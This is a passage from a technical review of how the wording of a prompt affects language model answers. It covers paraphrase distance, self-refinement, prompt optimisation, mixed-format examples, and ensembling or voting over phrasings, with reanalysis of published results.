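In 2025, Fu and Barez reported a more encouraging signal in *Same Question, Different Words*. They used the same 100 queries and their paraphrases, but only one model, Llama-2-13b-chat. A separate reward model, which rates answers on 19 qualities such as helpfulness and safety, scored the responses. They summarized each prompt numerically as an embedding, the hidden state of its last token after the 20th of the model's 40 layers, and measured the straight-line distance between embeddings.

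They found that the worst paraphrase of a query tends to lie far from the original phrasing, farther on average than two paraphrases of the same query lie from each other. The farther the worst paraphrase was from the original, the worse its answer tended to be compared with the answer to the original (Spearman rank correlation of 0.36).

A correlation of that size is real but modest, with one variable accounting for about 13% of the variation in the other's ranking. Of two queries, the one whose worst paraphrase is farther from the original will also lose more quality about 62% of the time, assuming both quantities have roughly bell-shaped distributions. With 100 queries, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.18 to 0.52.

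The correlation also doesn't show that a selector could use distance to predict which phrasing of a query will do badly. Fu and Barez calculated it across queries, after scoring all the answers to find each query's worst paraphrase. It shows that queries with a distant worst paraphrase tend to have a bigger drop, but it doesn't show how often the most distant phrasing of a query is the worst one.

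The comparison of average distances also has a weakness. People wrote the original queries and GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, so the paraphrases may resemble each other more than they resemble the original. Any paraphrase, good or bad, would then seem unusually far from the original. A better test would compare the worst paraphrase's distance from the original with the distances of the other nine.

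Even a strong relationship would be awkward to use in a chat product, because a user's request arrives in one phrasing, with no "original" to measure from. The engineer could generate paraphrases and measure how far the user's phrasing is from their centre, but that centre is not necessarily a good phrasing. In Cao and colleagues' results, two of the seven models did worse on the original phrasings than on the average of all eleven. Fu and Barez used their finding to motivate a training method that simulates distant phrasings inside the model, rather than to build a selector.

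*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a benchmark for predicting which phrasings of a question a model will answer incorrectly. It uses a model to generate variations of questions from TriviaQA and HotpotQA, two collections of factual questions, and labels each variation by whether a model answers it correctly. A predictor must then predict the label from the prompt. High accuracy on this task wouldn't show that the predictor can choose between phrasings, because it could score well by recognising hard questions. A better test would compare phrasings of the same question, using only questions that the model answers correctly in some phrasings and incorrectly in others.

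### When a model rewrites the request

Self-refinement needs no separate selector, because the same model rewrites the prompt in its own words and then answers it. Cao and colleagues applied this to all eleven phrasings of each query with three Llama models, and almost every score got worse.

| Model | Average | Per-query worst | Per-query best | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 19.52 → 9.48 | 5.42 → 1.05 | 43.54 → 27.38 | 13.32 → 8.72 |
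| Llama-2-13b-chat | 23.97 → 10.82 | 4.83 → 1.32 | 52.05 → 31.40 | 16.25 → 10.46 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 29.18 → 15.65 | 9.38 → 1.02 | 54.86 → 49.80 | 15.61 → 17.33 |

Self-refinement lowered the average win rate by 10 to 14 points, or roughly half, and the per-query worst score fell to about 1% for all three models. It also lowered the average for three other fine-tuned models when Fu and Barez used it as a baseline.

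For the two smaller models, the standard deviation rose as a share of the average score, from 68% to 92% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 68% to 97% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The standard deviation itself fell, but only because the scores were closer to zero, so the drop is not evidence of better robustness.

Cao and colleagues concluded that prompt engineering without test data can make a model behave worse, but they did not test why. Average performance halved when the models rewrote the prompts. The models' inability to tell good prompts from bad ones cannot by itself explain this drop, because random paraphrases would have left the average roughly unchanged. Either the rewrites no longer asked for the same thing, or the models' wording was much worse than the benchmark's.

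A change of meaning seems the more likely cause. Many requests include material for the model to work on, such as a text to edit or an email to classify. A small model told to improve the spam prompt might produce "How can I tell whether an email is spam?" and drop the subject line. It might also answer the question instead of rewriting it, or add requirements the user never mentioned. The model would then give a reasonable answer to the wrong request. The results for the 70-billion-parameter model fit this explanation. Its best score fell by only five points while its average fell by more than thirteen, which could happen if some rewrites were harmless and others ruined the answer.

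The models' age and size may explain much of the failure. Within the Llama family, though, larger models did little better. With self-refinement, the three models lost 51%, 55% and 46% of their average win rate, from smallest to largest. The test needs repeating with current models, which follow complicated instructions far more reliably.

Two papers from 2025 use more cautious forms of rewriting. *Learning to Rewrite Prompts for Bootstrapping LLMs on Downstream Tasks* keeps the instruction fixed and rewrites only the input, such as a sentence that the model has to translate. The paper calls the results with smaller models as rewriters "unsatisfactory", which suggests that the rewriter's ability matters. It also acknowledges that rewriting doesn't always help, and adds a filter that judges each rewrite by text similarity. Such a filter can catch a rewrite that has lost half its content, but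 it is less suited to catching one that drops the word "not", since the two texts would still be nearly identical.

*Conversational User-AI Intervention* (2025) first checks whether a prompt needs changing. The rewriter uses the conversation so far to identify what the request lacks and what a rewrite would have to assume about the user, and it leaves adequate prompts alone. A person or a judge model then compares the answer to the rewritten prompt with the answer to the original. This is a sensible way to test whether a rewrite helped, but rewrites can win most comparisons without raising the worst score. If rewriting improves nine phrasings of a request and ruins the tenth, it wins nine of ten comparisons but lowers the worst score for that request.

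Testing worst-case performance would mean rewriting every equivalent phrasing of a query and taking the lowest score among the resulting answers. A rewriter would do well only if it turned every phrasing into a prompt that works. The safest outcome would be for all the phrasings to become the same good prompt, because the user's wording would then no longer matter. Telling a model to improve each prompt separately does nothing to make the rewritten prompts more alike.

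### Searching for a better template

Prospects are better for a developer who has one task and some labeled examples, because the score on those examples supplies the missing signal. Automatic prompt optimisation is a search that uses this score. A language model proposes several candidate templates, a program runs each one on the labeled examples, and the program keeps those with the highest scores. Many methods repeat the cycle, giving the proposing model the best templates so far or a description of their mistakes. In the notation used earlier, where s(q, p) is the score on query q under phrasing p, the search tries to

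choose p to maximise mean over q of s(q, p).

*DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) builds on InstructZero, a method that searches for a good instruction without access to the target model's internals. InstructZero searches through soft prompts, which are short lists of numbers that influence what a model writes, instead of through all possible sentences. An open model receives a soft prompt and a few examples of the task, then writes an instruction. The target model, in this case ChatGPT, follows that instruction on a validation set. A statistical model estimates which soft prompts would score well and selects the next ones to try, favouring those that look good or whose results are still uncertain.

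The best score in such a search usually overstates the prompt's true accuracy. In Li's experiments, each round tried 25 soft prompts on a validation set of 20 examples. If all 25 resulting instructions had a true accuracy of 70% and their errors were unrelated, the best-scoring one would typically get 18 of the 20 right by chance, or 90%. This is why Mizrahi and colleagues advise confirming the choice on fresh examples.

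A successful search gives the developer a template with a high average score, but it can't raise the worst-case scores over a fixed set of phrasings. The scores s(q, p) form a table with a row for each query and a column for each phrasing. The search finds the column with the best average but changes none of the cells, so the per-query worst score and the worst-template score stay the same.

A company that sorts incoming emails with a fixed instruction can pick the best wording and ignore the others, since nobody will use them. But in a chat product, the developer controls only the text placed before the user's message, and the user words the request. Optimising the developer's text may raise the average quality of answers, but two users who ask the same thing in different words can still get answers of different quality.

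### Optimising for the worst case

*Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that prompt optimisation methods almost exclusively maximise a single measure, such as accuracy, and ignore stability across paraphrases. A few recent methods optimise for the worst case instead, though not always the worst case across different wordings.

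Wan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Magic Words*, address wording directly. They argue that an ordinary search tends to find templates that do well only in one exact form, and they propose a method called TARE to find templates whose paraphrases also work. If N(p) is the set of paraphrases close to template p, their objective is equivalent to this one:

choose p to maximise min over p′ in N(p) of [ mean over q of s(q, p′) ].

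This is the worst-template score over the paraphrases of p. Since nobody can list every paraphrase, TARE estimates the minimum from a small sample. One of the examples starts with a template that tells the model to act as a helpful counting assistant, count the objects in a text, think step by step, and give only the final number. One round of the search works as follows:

1. A language model writes three paraphrases of the template. One of them replaces "helpful" with "supportive" and "count" with "tally".
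2. The target model answers three training questions under each paraphrase, and the paraphrase with the lowest score becomes the current worst case.
3. A second language model reads the template, its worst paraphrase, their scores and a description of what went wrong, and proposes a revised template.
4. The program samples three new paraphrases of the old template and three of the revised one. It prefers the template whose worst paraphrase scores higher.
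5. A separate validation set checks that the worst paraphrase has really improved. If it hasn't, the program rejects the change.

Wan and colleagues compared TARE with TextGrad, which revises a template using written criticism of its mistakes. They tested five models on three reasoning tasks and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with twelve rounds per task. TARE's templates were at least as accurate as TextGrad's in every case, and a refined version, ATARE, beat TextGrad by up to 14 points. With Llama 3 8B on a task about tracking shuffled objects, accuracy was 64.5% for TextGrad, 72.3% for TARE and 78.5% for ATARE. On GSM8K, the same model scored 81.8% with every method, including a plain instruction to think step by step. The three reasoning tasks had only 100 test questions each, so a lead of two or three points could be due to chance.

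These figures measure the test accuracy of the final templates, not how far it falls when someone rewords them. They show that searching for a stable template can produce a more accurate one, perhaps because a template that works in several wordings is less likely to have scored well by luck on a few training questions. They don't show whether worst-case accuracy improved on unseen phrasings. Testing that would require writing new paraphrases of the TARE and TextGrad templates after the search, preferably with a different model, and comparing the lowest scores.

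TARE's search may also miss very bad phrasings. It samples only three paraphrases at a time, and the first section showed that a sample's minimum approaches the true minimum slowly as the number of phrasings grows. The paraphrases in the counting example are also close copies of the template, with the same four parts in the same order, while a user's rewording can differ far more. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which trains a small model to write more varied paraphrases, finds that Qwen3 models tend to produce conservative or near-copy paraphrases to preserve the meaning.

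Another result suggests that TARE's gains may not come from targeting the worst case. When Wan and colleagues cut the number of sampled paraphrases from three to one or two, accuracy fell only slightly, even though the "worst" paraphrase in a sample of one is just a random paraphrase. Accuracy fell more when they removed the paraphrase step. Testing a template on some other wording therefore seems useful, but searching hard for the worst wording has yet to show much benefit.

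ATARE departs further from the worst case. It estimates how much accuracy drops when a given part of the template changes, and then changes the sensitive parts less often. In the counting example, it freely rewrites "helpful counting assistant" but changes the rule to give only a number less often. This keeps the paraphrases faithful to the task, but it also steers the search away from the wordings most likely to cause a failure, which users could still choose because they will not know which parts are sensitive.

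Li's method, DRO-InstructZero, is also a form of worst-case optimisation, but the thing that varies is the data. It assumes that the questions a product meets in use may differ from those in the validation set, and looks for a template that would do well on any similar mix of questions. If U is the set of such mixes, the objective is to

choose p to maximise min over Q in U of [ mean over q drawn from Q of s(q, p) ].

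Suppose 90% of a company's validation emails are about billing and 10% are about login problems. A template that handles billing perfectly and fails on every login problem scores 90%. The minimum in the formula gives extra weight to login problems, which lowers that template's score and favours a more balanced one. This method is called distributionally robust optimisation. It protects against a change in what people ask, but p stays the same, so the objective doesn't penalise a template that fails when someone rewords it.

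Li's results are hard to assess. Li reports that mean accuracy across 32 tasks rose from 71.9% with InstructZero to 75.6%, with 18 tasks improving and six getting worse. For rewriting text in a formal style, the abstract gives a rise from 61.3% to about 85–90%, but the results section gives a rise from only 63% to 68%. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* describes a method with a similar aim, called Generalised Prompt Optimisation. It adds unlabeled data from a second group, such as a different population of users, to raise performance on the group where the prompt does worst. Again, the groups differ in their data, not in how they would word the same request.

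For a chat product, a more suitable objective would keep the developer's text p fixed across users and vary the wording of each request. If R(q) is a set of equivalent phrasings of request q, the developer would

choose p to maximise mean over q of [ min over r in R(q) of s(r, p) ].

The per-query worst score is the lowest score a model gets across equivalent phrasings of a request. Computing it needs no additional labels, since the phrasings have the same correct answer, but it multiplies the number of model calls by the number of phrasings. The methods described above all score each request in only one wording. How much a fixed introductory text could improve the worst score is an open question. Such a text could plausibly make the answer format consistent for every user, but it seems less likely to help with questions whose answers the model has only partly learned.

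### Worked examples in mixed formats

A developer can also make a model less sensitive to a prompt's wording by adding worked examples, a practice called few-shot prompting. Each example pairs an input with its correct output, and the new input comes last. The examples show the model which labels exist and what an answer should look like, so they ought to prevent some of the failures that Liu and Meng observed, in which a reworded prompt led to conversational prose instead of a label. However, the model's accuracy can also depend on the choice, order and format of the examples.

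Ngweta, Kate and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLMs Robustness to Changes in Prompt Format Styles*, tried to reduce the effect of format with a method called Mixture of Formats. In an ordinary few-shot prompt, all the examples have the same layout, such as "Passage:" and "Answer:" separated by a line break. A Mixture of Formats prompt gives each example a different layout and instructs the model to rewrite each example's question and answer in another layout. The idea comes from image recognition, where training on pictures in many styles discourages a system from associating a style with a label. Mixture of Formats varies only the prompt and doesn't change the model's weights.

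Ngweta and colleagues tested four models on 16 datasets. For each dataset, they made ten ordinary prompts and ten with mixed formats, each with five examples, and measured accuracy on 1,000 inputs. The table gives results for Llama 3 70B Instruct, the largest of the four, on six of the datasets. Each range runs from the worst template's score to the best template's.

| Task | Ordinary few-shot | Mixture of Formats |
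|---|---|---|
| Type of stereotype in a sentence | 81.1–86.0% | 88.0–90.0% |
| Stereotype detection | 13.9–22.9% | 71.2–79.5% |
| Similarity of two sentences | 24.8–52.4% | 46.4–53.5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 62.4–83.9% | 78.7–85.1% |
| Type of toxic language in a tweet | 44.3–66.6% | 47.9–63.9% |
| Counting words with a given letter | 47.2–50.7% | 47.5–51.2% |

Five examples in an ordinary prompt are not enough to make a model insensitive to format. The best and worst templates still scored more than 20 points apart on three of the six tasks. Mixture of Formats raised the worst-template score on all six, by 0.3 to 57.3 points, and lowered the best-template score on only one. On sentence similarity, it raised the worst-template score by more than 21 points and the best by one point.

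The 57-point gain on stereotype detection probably has a different cause. With ordinary prompts, Llama 3 70B averaged 15.4% on this task, while the much smaller Llama-2-13b-chat averaged 57.8%. The larger model is unlikely to be so much worse at detecting stereotypes. More plausibly, it gave answers in a form the scoring program did not accept, and the mixed-format prompt corrected that. The improvement is just as valuable to a developer whose software reads the output, but it isn't evidence that the prompt made the model better at detecting stereotypes.

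Results for the other models were less consistent. Ngweta and colleagues reported average accuracies for all four models on five tasks, and Mixture of Formats raised 12 of these 20 averages and lowered eight. Falcon-11B's average fell from 63.8% to 55.3% on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The gap between the best and worst templates also widened for some combinations of model and dataset, and they leave the reason for future work. They tested the mixed layouts and the rewriting instruction only together, so it is unclear which produced the gains.

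Mixture of Formats needs little compute, since it involves no search and only one answer per query. It requires worked examples of the task, which a developer may have but a person with a single question usually doesn't. Ngweta and colleagues varied only the layout of the prompt, such as its labels and separators, and scored each template by its average. A developer could use the same design to test whether examples written in several wordings would similarly protect against paraphrases.

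## Combining answers over several phrasings

Choosing or rewriting a prompt helps only if someone can tell a good phrasing from a bad one. Voting doesn't require this, because it combines the model's answers to several phrasings of the request, and a bad phrasing does limited damage as long as the others outweigh it.

### Averaging at each token

Cao and colleagues combined the phrasings while the model was writing. Before each token, the model calculates the probability of every candidate separately for each phrasing of the query, and a program averages the results:

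P(next token | text so far) = mean over p of P(next token | p, text so far)

Suppose a model has three phrasings of a question about a suspicious email and is about to write the first word of its answer. The program averages the model's next-token probabilities across the three phrasings, picks a token from the averaged probabilities, and adds it to the answer under every phrasing. It repeats this until the answer is complete.

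| Phrasing | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.42 |

If the program takes the most probable word, the answer begins with "Yes" under all three phrasings, and the model then predicts the second word given that beginning. A majority vote would produce "No", because "No" is more probable under two of the three phrasings. Averaging takes the model's confidence into account, which helps when the phrasing that makes it most confident leads to the right answer and hurts when it leads to the wrong one.

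### What voting did to the floor

Voting raised the per-query worst win rate of all three Llama 2 models that Cao and colleagues tested. With voting, every phrasing of a query gets the same answer, so the worst, average and best scores are equal. Part of the gain in the worst score comes from removing the differences between phrasings, and equals the old average minus the old worst score. The rest is the change in quality, which equals the new score minus the old average. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published scores.

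| Model | Worst before | Average before | Best before | All three after | Gain from removing the spread | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 5.42 | 19.52 | 43.54 | 22.35 | 14.10 | +2.83 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 4.83 | 23.97 | 52.05 | 17.26 | 19.14 | −6.71 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 9.38 | 29.18 | 54.86 | 31.36 | 19.80 | +2.18 |

Most of the improvement comes from removing the spread. The changes in quality are small and go in both directions. With 100 queries, a win rate of 22% could have a standard error of up to four points, so the two increases may be due to chance.

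Any rule that gives all eleven phrasings the same answer would also remove the spread. The program could look up the benchmark's original phrasing of the query and answer only that. Each model's worst score would then equal its score on the original phrasings (25.61%, 27.48% and 32.23%). All three are higher than the scores with voting, and the rule needs about one eleventh of the computation. A real product can't use this rule because it has no list in which to look up the user's request, but the voting experiment relied on the same kind of list.

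Some of the spread was also luck, because the old worst score is the lowest from eleven separately written answers, while the new score comes from one shared answer. If the model samples its words at random, the lowest score from eleven repeated votes would also be below 22.35%.

### Why averaging leaves quality about the same

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, give a mathematical reason to expect little change in quality. Suppose a system draws complete answers from an equal mixture of the model's answers under several prompts. Its expected accuracy is then

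accuracy of the mixture = mean over p of accuracy under p,

which can never exceed the accuracy of the best prompt. Drawing from the mixture amounts to choosing one of the prompts at random and answering that.

Always taking the most probable answer works better than drawing an answer at random from the averaged probabilities when those probabilities favour the right answer, and worse when they favour a wrong one. In the email example, if "Yes" is correct, drawing gives the right answer 58% of the time, which is the mean of 90%, 40% and 45%, while taking the most probable answer is right every time. If "No" is correct, drawing is right 42% of the time and taking the most probable answer is never right.

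Choosing the most probable answer is easy when there are two possible labels, but not when the answer is an essay, because nobody can list all possible essays. Averaging token by token also only approximates a mixture of complete answers. Suppose the model would have written the answer so far with a probability of 10% under phrasing 1 and 1% under phrasing 2. A true mixture of answers would now give phrasing 1 ten times the weight of phrasing 2. The method Cao and colleagues used keeps the weights equal, so phrasing 2 influences the next token as much as phrasing 1 does, even though phrasing 2 would rarely have led to this text.

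Chan and colleagues demonstrated a related distortion with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. To find people who were both physicists and authors, they combined the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" by multiplying probabilities instead of averaging them. Multiplying the probabilities of complete answers favoured names such as Carl Sagan. Multiplying one token at a time gave too much weight to "a great guy", because each of its words is a plausible continuation of both prompts. When compared with scores from a prompt that asked for a favorite "physicist and author", the complete-answer scores had a correlation of 0.958 and the token-by-token scores had a correlation of 0.090.

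Their remedy, sequential Monte Carlo, keeps several partial answers at once. It regularly drops those that look improbable under the combined prompts and copies the more promising ones. It also allows rules other than averaging, such as taking the minimum probability across the prompts, which gives an answer a high score only if every prompt makes it fairly probable. In the email example, the minimum is 0.40 for "Yes" and 0.10 for "No", or 80% and 20% after rescaling.

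Chan and colleagues tested these rules with pairs of prompts on three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The combinations generally beat the better prompt of the pair on writing database queries, school mathematics, sorting words and producing valid JSON, but not on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. The minimum rule did best overall. Chan and colleagues suggest that combining prompts helps most when both do moderately well on the same question, and little when one already succeeds or both fail. When a combination beats the better prompt, it improves on both the worst and the best score in the pair. Whether these gains hold for eleven paraphrases of one user's request is untested.

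### When each user has a different set of paraphrases

The main limitation of Cao and colleagues' experiment is that every phrasing of a query shared one fixed set of paraphrases, which they had checked and revised by hand. A chat product would have to generate the set from the user's own wording, so two people who asked the same thing differently could get different sets and different answers. Cao and colleagues suggest that generating paraphrases and voting would still give satisfactory results for a user with a poor prompt, but they did not test this.

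Combining answers works less well the more a phrasing has in common with its paraphrases. If a user lists the facts in a confusing order, for example, the paraphrases may keep that order. Suppose half of the variance in quality between phrasings comes from features that the paraphrases keep, and half from features that vary independently among them. Averaging over ten paraphrases would cut the second half to a tenth and leave the first unchanged. That leaves 55% of the variance, so the standard deviation between users would be 74% of what it was.

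Automatic paraphrasing also introduces mistakes. A single paraphrase that changes the question contributes only one of the eleven votes, but a mistake that several paraphrases share is more likely to change the final answer.

A proper test would generate a new set of paraphrases from each of a query's eleven phrasings, vote over the answers to each set, and take the lowest of the eleven scores. None of the voting experiments described here did this.

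### Template ensembles

Voronov and colleagues proposed Template Ensembles in 2024 for classification with worked examples, and tested the method with different sets of templates. It averages the probability that the model gives each label across several templates, then chooses the label with the highest average. Accuracy usually stopped improving at four or five templates. Smaller ensembles were sometimes unstable because one bad template could lower their accuracy.

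Voronov and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random seeds and drew templates at random, so the variation between ensembles reflects the choice of templates. The table shows accuracy on SST-2, a test of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with two worked examples in the prompt. The number after each ± is a standard deviation.

| Model | One template | Ensemble of five |
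|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 65 ± 17% | 74 ± 7% |
| Falcon 7B | 77 ± 16% | 81 ± 0% |
| Falcon 40B | 79 ± 17% | 93 ± 1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 79 ± 17% | 85 ± 9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 83 ± 14% | 95 ± 1% |

For three of the five models, the choice of templates in the ensemble hardly mattered. Average accuracy also rose by 4 to 14 points. This is possible because the program picks the more probable of two labels instead of sampling a label from the mixture. With Llama 2 13B, ensembles still differed considerably.

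These results are encouraging for a developer with a fixed task, but less so for a chat user. All the ensembles drew from the same pool of 216 templates, whereas two users' paraphrases would start from different prompts. The accuracy is also an average over a dataset, so ensembles with similar accuracy can still give different answers to a particular question.

### A comparison of five methods

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, compared template ensembles with other methods on the same models and tasks. They used eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. The templates differed only in format, such as separators, capital letters and the style of option labels. The comparison covered five methods:

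- Batch Calibration corrects a template's bias towards certain labels. It calculates each label's average log-probability over a batch of inputs and subtracts it from that label's score on each input.
- Template Ensembles average the label probabilities over five formats.
- Sensitivity-aware decoding replaces 15% of the prompt's tokens with random ones, several times over, and penalises outputs whose probability changes a lot.
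- Fine-tuning on varied formats trains a small set of added weights on examples that appear in several formats.
- Fine-tuning with a consistency loss does the same but also penalises the model for responding differently to two formats of one example.

No method worked well in every setting. Batch Calibration was very fragile when some labels were much more common than others, because a label that is correct for 90% of inputs also has a high average score, which the method treats as bias. Light fine-tuning on varied formats did little for robustness, and adding the consistency loss lowered accuracy and widened the gap between formats for every model. Template Ensembles did not give the small models the accuracy gain that Voronov and colleagues had found. Seleznyov and colleagues attribute this to outlier formats, which can pull an average towards a wrong label, as phrasing 1 could in the email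 example.

They then tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, two much larger models from early 2025, on ten of the tasks. They used a majority vote over the answers because companies often withhold the model probabilities needed for averaging. The accuracy in the table is the median over formats, averaged over tasks.

| Model and method | Median accuracy | Standard deviation | Best-to-worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|
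| Llama 3.1 8B, one format | 56.3% | 5.2 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, one format | 60.5% | 5.8 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V3, one format | 74.1% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V3, majority vote | 74.2% | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1, one format | 62.4% | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4.1, majority vote | 62.5% | 0.5 | 1.8 |

The vote reduced the gap in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task, and by at least 44% in nine of them. The reduction matters most on the few tasks where even these models had a gap of 8 to 10 points. The gap did not fall to zero, so the result still seems to have depended on which formats were included in the vote.

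Seleznyov and colleagues report the median score and the spread between the best and worst formats, but not the worst score itself. That score can't be above the median, or below the median minus the spread. For DeepSeek V3, it was therefore between 69.6% and 74.1% with one format, and between 71.4% and 74.2% with voting. These ranges overlap, so the figures don't prove that voting raised the worst score. If the best and worst formats were equally far from the median, voting raised it by about one point for DeepSeek V3 and 0.8 points for GPT-4.1. That is a small improvement for running the model several times per question, though these models had little to gain on formatting.

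The study also found that models were more sensitive to format when they wrote out an answer than when a program ranked the possible labels by probability. This differs from the results of Hua and colleagues, whose judge model could accept a correct written answer in an unexpected form.

### Majority votes over paraphrases

A majority vote suits questions with short answers, such as a number or an option letter. The basic technique, self-consistency, uses a single phrasing. The model writes several chains of reasoning with some randomness in its word choice, and the program returns the most common final answer.

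Voting turns a moderate advantage for the right answer into a large one. The model in the earlier example had an 80% chance of passing a query under any phrasing and a per-query worst score of 8.6%. If the query is a yes-or-no question and the errors are independent, the majority of eleven answers is right 98.8% of the time. But if the chance of a right answer is 40%, a vote among three lowers it to 35%, and larger votes lower it further. In this example, eleven answers to a single phrasing would work as well as one answer to each of eleven phrasings. A fair test of paraphrasing therefore has to compare it with the same number of answers to the original wording.

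According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a majority vote is certain to be stable if more than half of the voters give the same answer and those voters all keep giving it when the input changes. The remaining voters then cannot change the outcome. The stable answer can still be wrong, because the condition requires only that the majority be consistent.

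Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase and Solve*, came closest to testing a system that makes its own paraphrases. In their method, SCoP, a single model paraphrases a mathematics problem and then solves the paraphrases. The total number of answers is fixed at 40, so with eight paraphrases the model gives five answers to each. SCoP returns the most common answer.

They first measured how much the wording mattered. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered each problem 40 times in its original wording and 40 times in one paraphrase. The share of right answers rose by more than 25 percentage points for 11.7% of the paraphrases and fell by more than 25 for 13%. Random variation between two sets of 40 answers would produce a change that large at most 2% or 3% of the time. So either the phrasing affected a sizeable minority of the problems, or some paraphrases changed the problem itself. In one example,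 the share of right answers went from 5% to 100%.

The table shows GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy after voting. For the last row, the researchers gave the model eight examples of paraphrases that had made a problem easier. Finding these examples required some problems with known answers.

| 40 answers divided among | GSM8K | AQuA | MATH | MMLU mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 76.3% | 66.9% | 59.0% | 52.8% |
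| One paraphrase | 72.2% | 63.4% | 55.0% | 48.4% |
| Eight paraphrases | 79.3% | 68.1% | 59.5% | 55.6% |
| Eight paraphrases, with examples | 80.2% | 69.7% | 60.0% | 56.5% |

Replacing the original wording with a single paraphrase lowered accuracy on all four tests, by about four points. Dividing the answers among eight paraphrases instead raised accuracy above that of the original wording on all four, though the gains are small given that the tests had at most 300 questions. Llama-2-70b also improved on all four tests. Its largest gain was on MATH, from 10.5% to 28.1%, but it scored 24.6% with one paraphrase, so most of that gain did not come from combining wordings. With GPT-4 and worked solutions in the prompt, SCoP scored the same as the original wording on GSM8K and two to four points higher on the other tests, which had only 100 questions each.

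Zhou and colleagues emphasise large gains on "hard" problems, those where at most half of the 40 original answers were right. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on these problems rose from 24.5% to 39.4% with eight plain paraphrases. But they selected these problems for poor results with the original wording, so any new attempt would probably look better. By definition, most of the original answers to the other problems were right, and accuracy on those could only fall. The published figures imply that SCoP's gains on hard problems raised overall accuracy by about 4.7 points, while its losses on the others lowered it by about 1.7.

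SCoP always started from the benchmark's own wording, and Zhou and colleagues measured only its accuracy. Their experiment shows that voting over answers to automatic paraphrases can be more accurate than voting over the same number of answers to one phrasing, but not whether someone who words the problem badly gets the same answer as someone who words it well.

An older study, *Boosted Prompt Ensembles for Large Language Models* (Pitis, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), did vary the initial prompt. Its method builds a set of prompts step by step and takes a majority vote over all of them. The worked examples in each new prompt are questions on which the model's earlier answers disagreed, with the model's own reasoning. With OpenAI's Codex model on GSM8K, self-consistency scored 81.0% from an ordinary initial prompt, 78.9% from an automatically generated one and 70.3% from a nonsense one. The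 boosted ensemble scored 83.3%, 82.3% and 79.7%, so the lowest score rose by more than nine points and the highest by about two. However, the three prompts are not equivalent phrasings. On AQuA, the ensemble narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest scores only from 9 points to 7, and on a sample of MMLU it lowered the ordinary prompt's score by about two points.

Recent work uses paraphrases to check answers as well as to generate them. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) favours answers that recur when the model solves reworded versions of the problem, with weights that depend on how the wording differs. This method was 0.8 to 2.4 points more accurate than plain majority voting in all five comparisons, which again measured accuracy from one starting phrasing.

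### Choosing among written drafts

Two good emails will rarely be identical, so a program can't count votes for open-ended requests. It can instead choose the draft that most resembles the others:

choose draft y to maximise mean over the other drafts y′ of similarity(y, y′)

Choosing the answer most similar to the others is the same as a majority vote if similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) discusses choosing by similarity for robots that follow written instructions, whose outputs are movements and can't be counted as votes. Paraphrasing the instructions lowered one robot system's success rate by about 33 points. Choosing by similarity favours the typical draft, so it protects against a single bad phrasing but also passes over a single excellent one.

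Another option is to have a model read the drafts and then select one or write a better one. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) explains that voting uses only final answers, so it discards correct steps in a draft that ends with a mistake. A model that reads the drafts could combine a sound first half from one with a sound second half from another. But each draft adds to the text the model has to read, and models do worse on long inputs with a lot of misleading material.

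*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) adds that models usually aren't trained to write drafts that will be combined, so their drafts are too alike. Its method, ParaGator, trains the drafting and combining steps together. It rewards a set of drafts if at least one is right, which encourages variety, and rewards the combining step only if the final answer is right. ParaGator outperformed other methods of this kind on competition mathematics and scientific reasoning.

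These methods could in principle produce an answer better than the average draft, or even the best one, which averaging over complete answers can't do. They could be useful for paraphrases, since different wordings are one way to get varied drafts. But a model that chooses between drafts has to identify the better one, and ParaGator's drafts and evaluation both involve problems whose solutions can be verified, unlike requests for advice.

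### The price of a vote

Cao and colleagues say that voting takes several times as much computation as using a single phrasing. With eleven phrasings, the model must calculate eleven sets of probabilities for every token, and a product would also have to generate the paraphrases. The calculations can run in parallel, so the user need not wait eleven times as long. Reasoning models require even more extra computation because each answer may involve thousands of tokens of reasoning.

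A developer could also use the same computation to run a larger model. Running a 7-billion-parameter model on eleven phrasings takes roughly as much computation as running a 70-billion-parameter model once. In the results above, the small Llama model with voting scored 22.35% under every phrasing, while the large one without voting averaged 29.18% and had a per-query worst score of 9.38%. The larger model is better for the typical user, but voting with the smaller one is better for users with the worst phrasings, if voting works as well with automatic paraphrases as it did with the fixed set.

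Voting also lowers the best score per query, but that drop overstates what users lose, because nobody knew in advance which phrasing would produce the best answer. A fairer measure is the loss relative to the original, human-written phrasings, which was 0.87 points for the 70-billion-parameter model, 3.26 for the 7-billion one and 10.22 for the 13-billion one. With the 13-billion model, voting would therefore have protected other users but given much worse results to people who already wrote good prompts.

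## Training with a consistency loss

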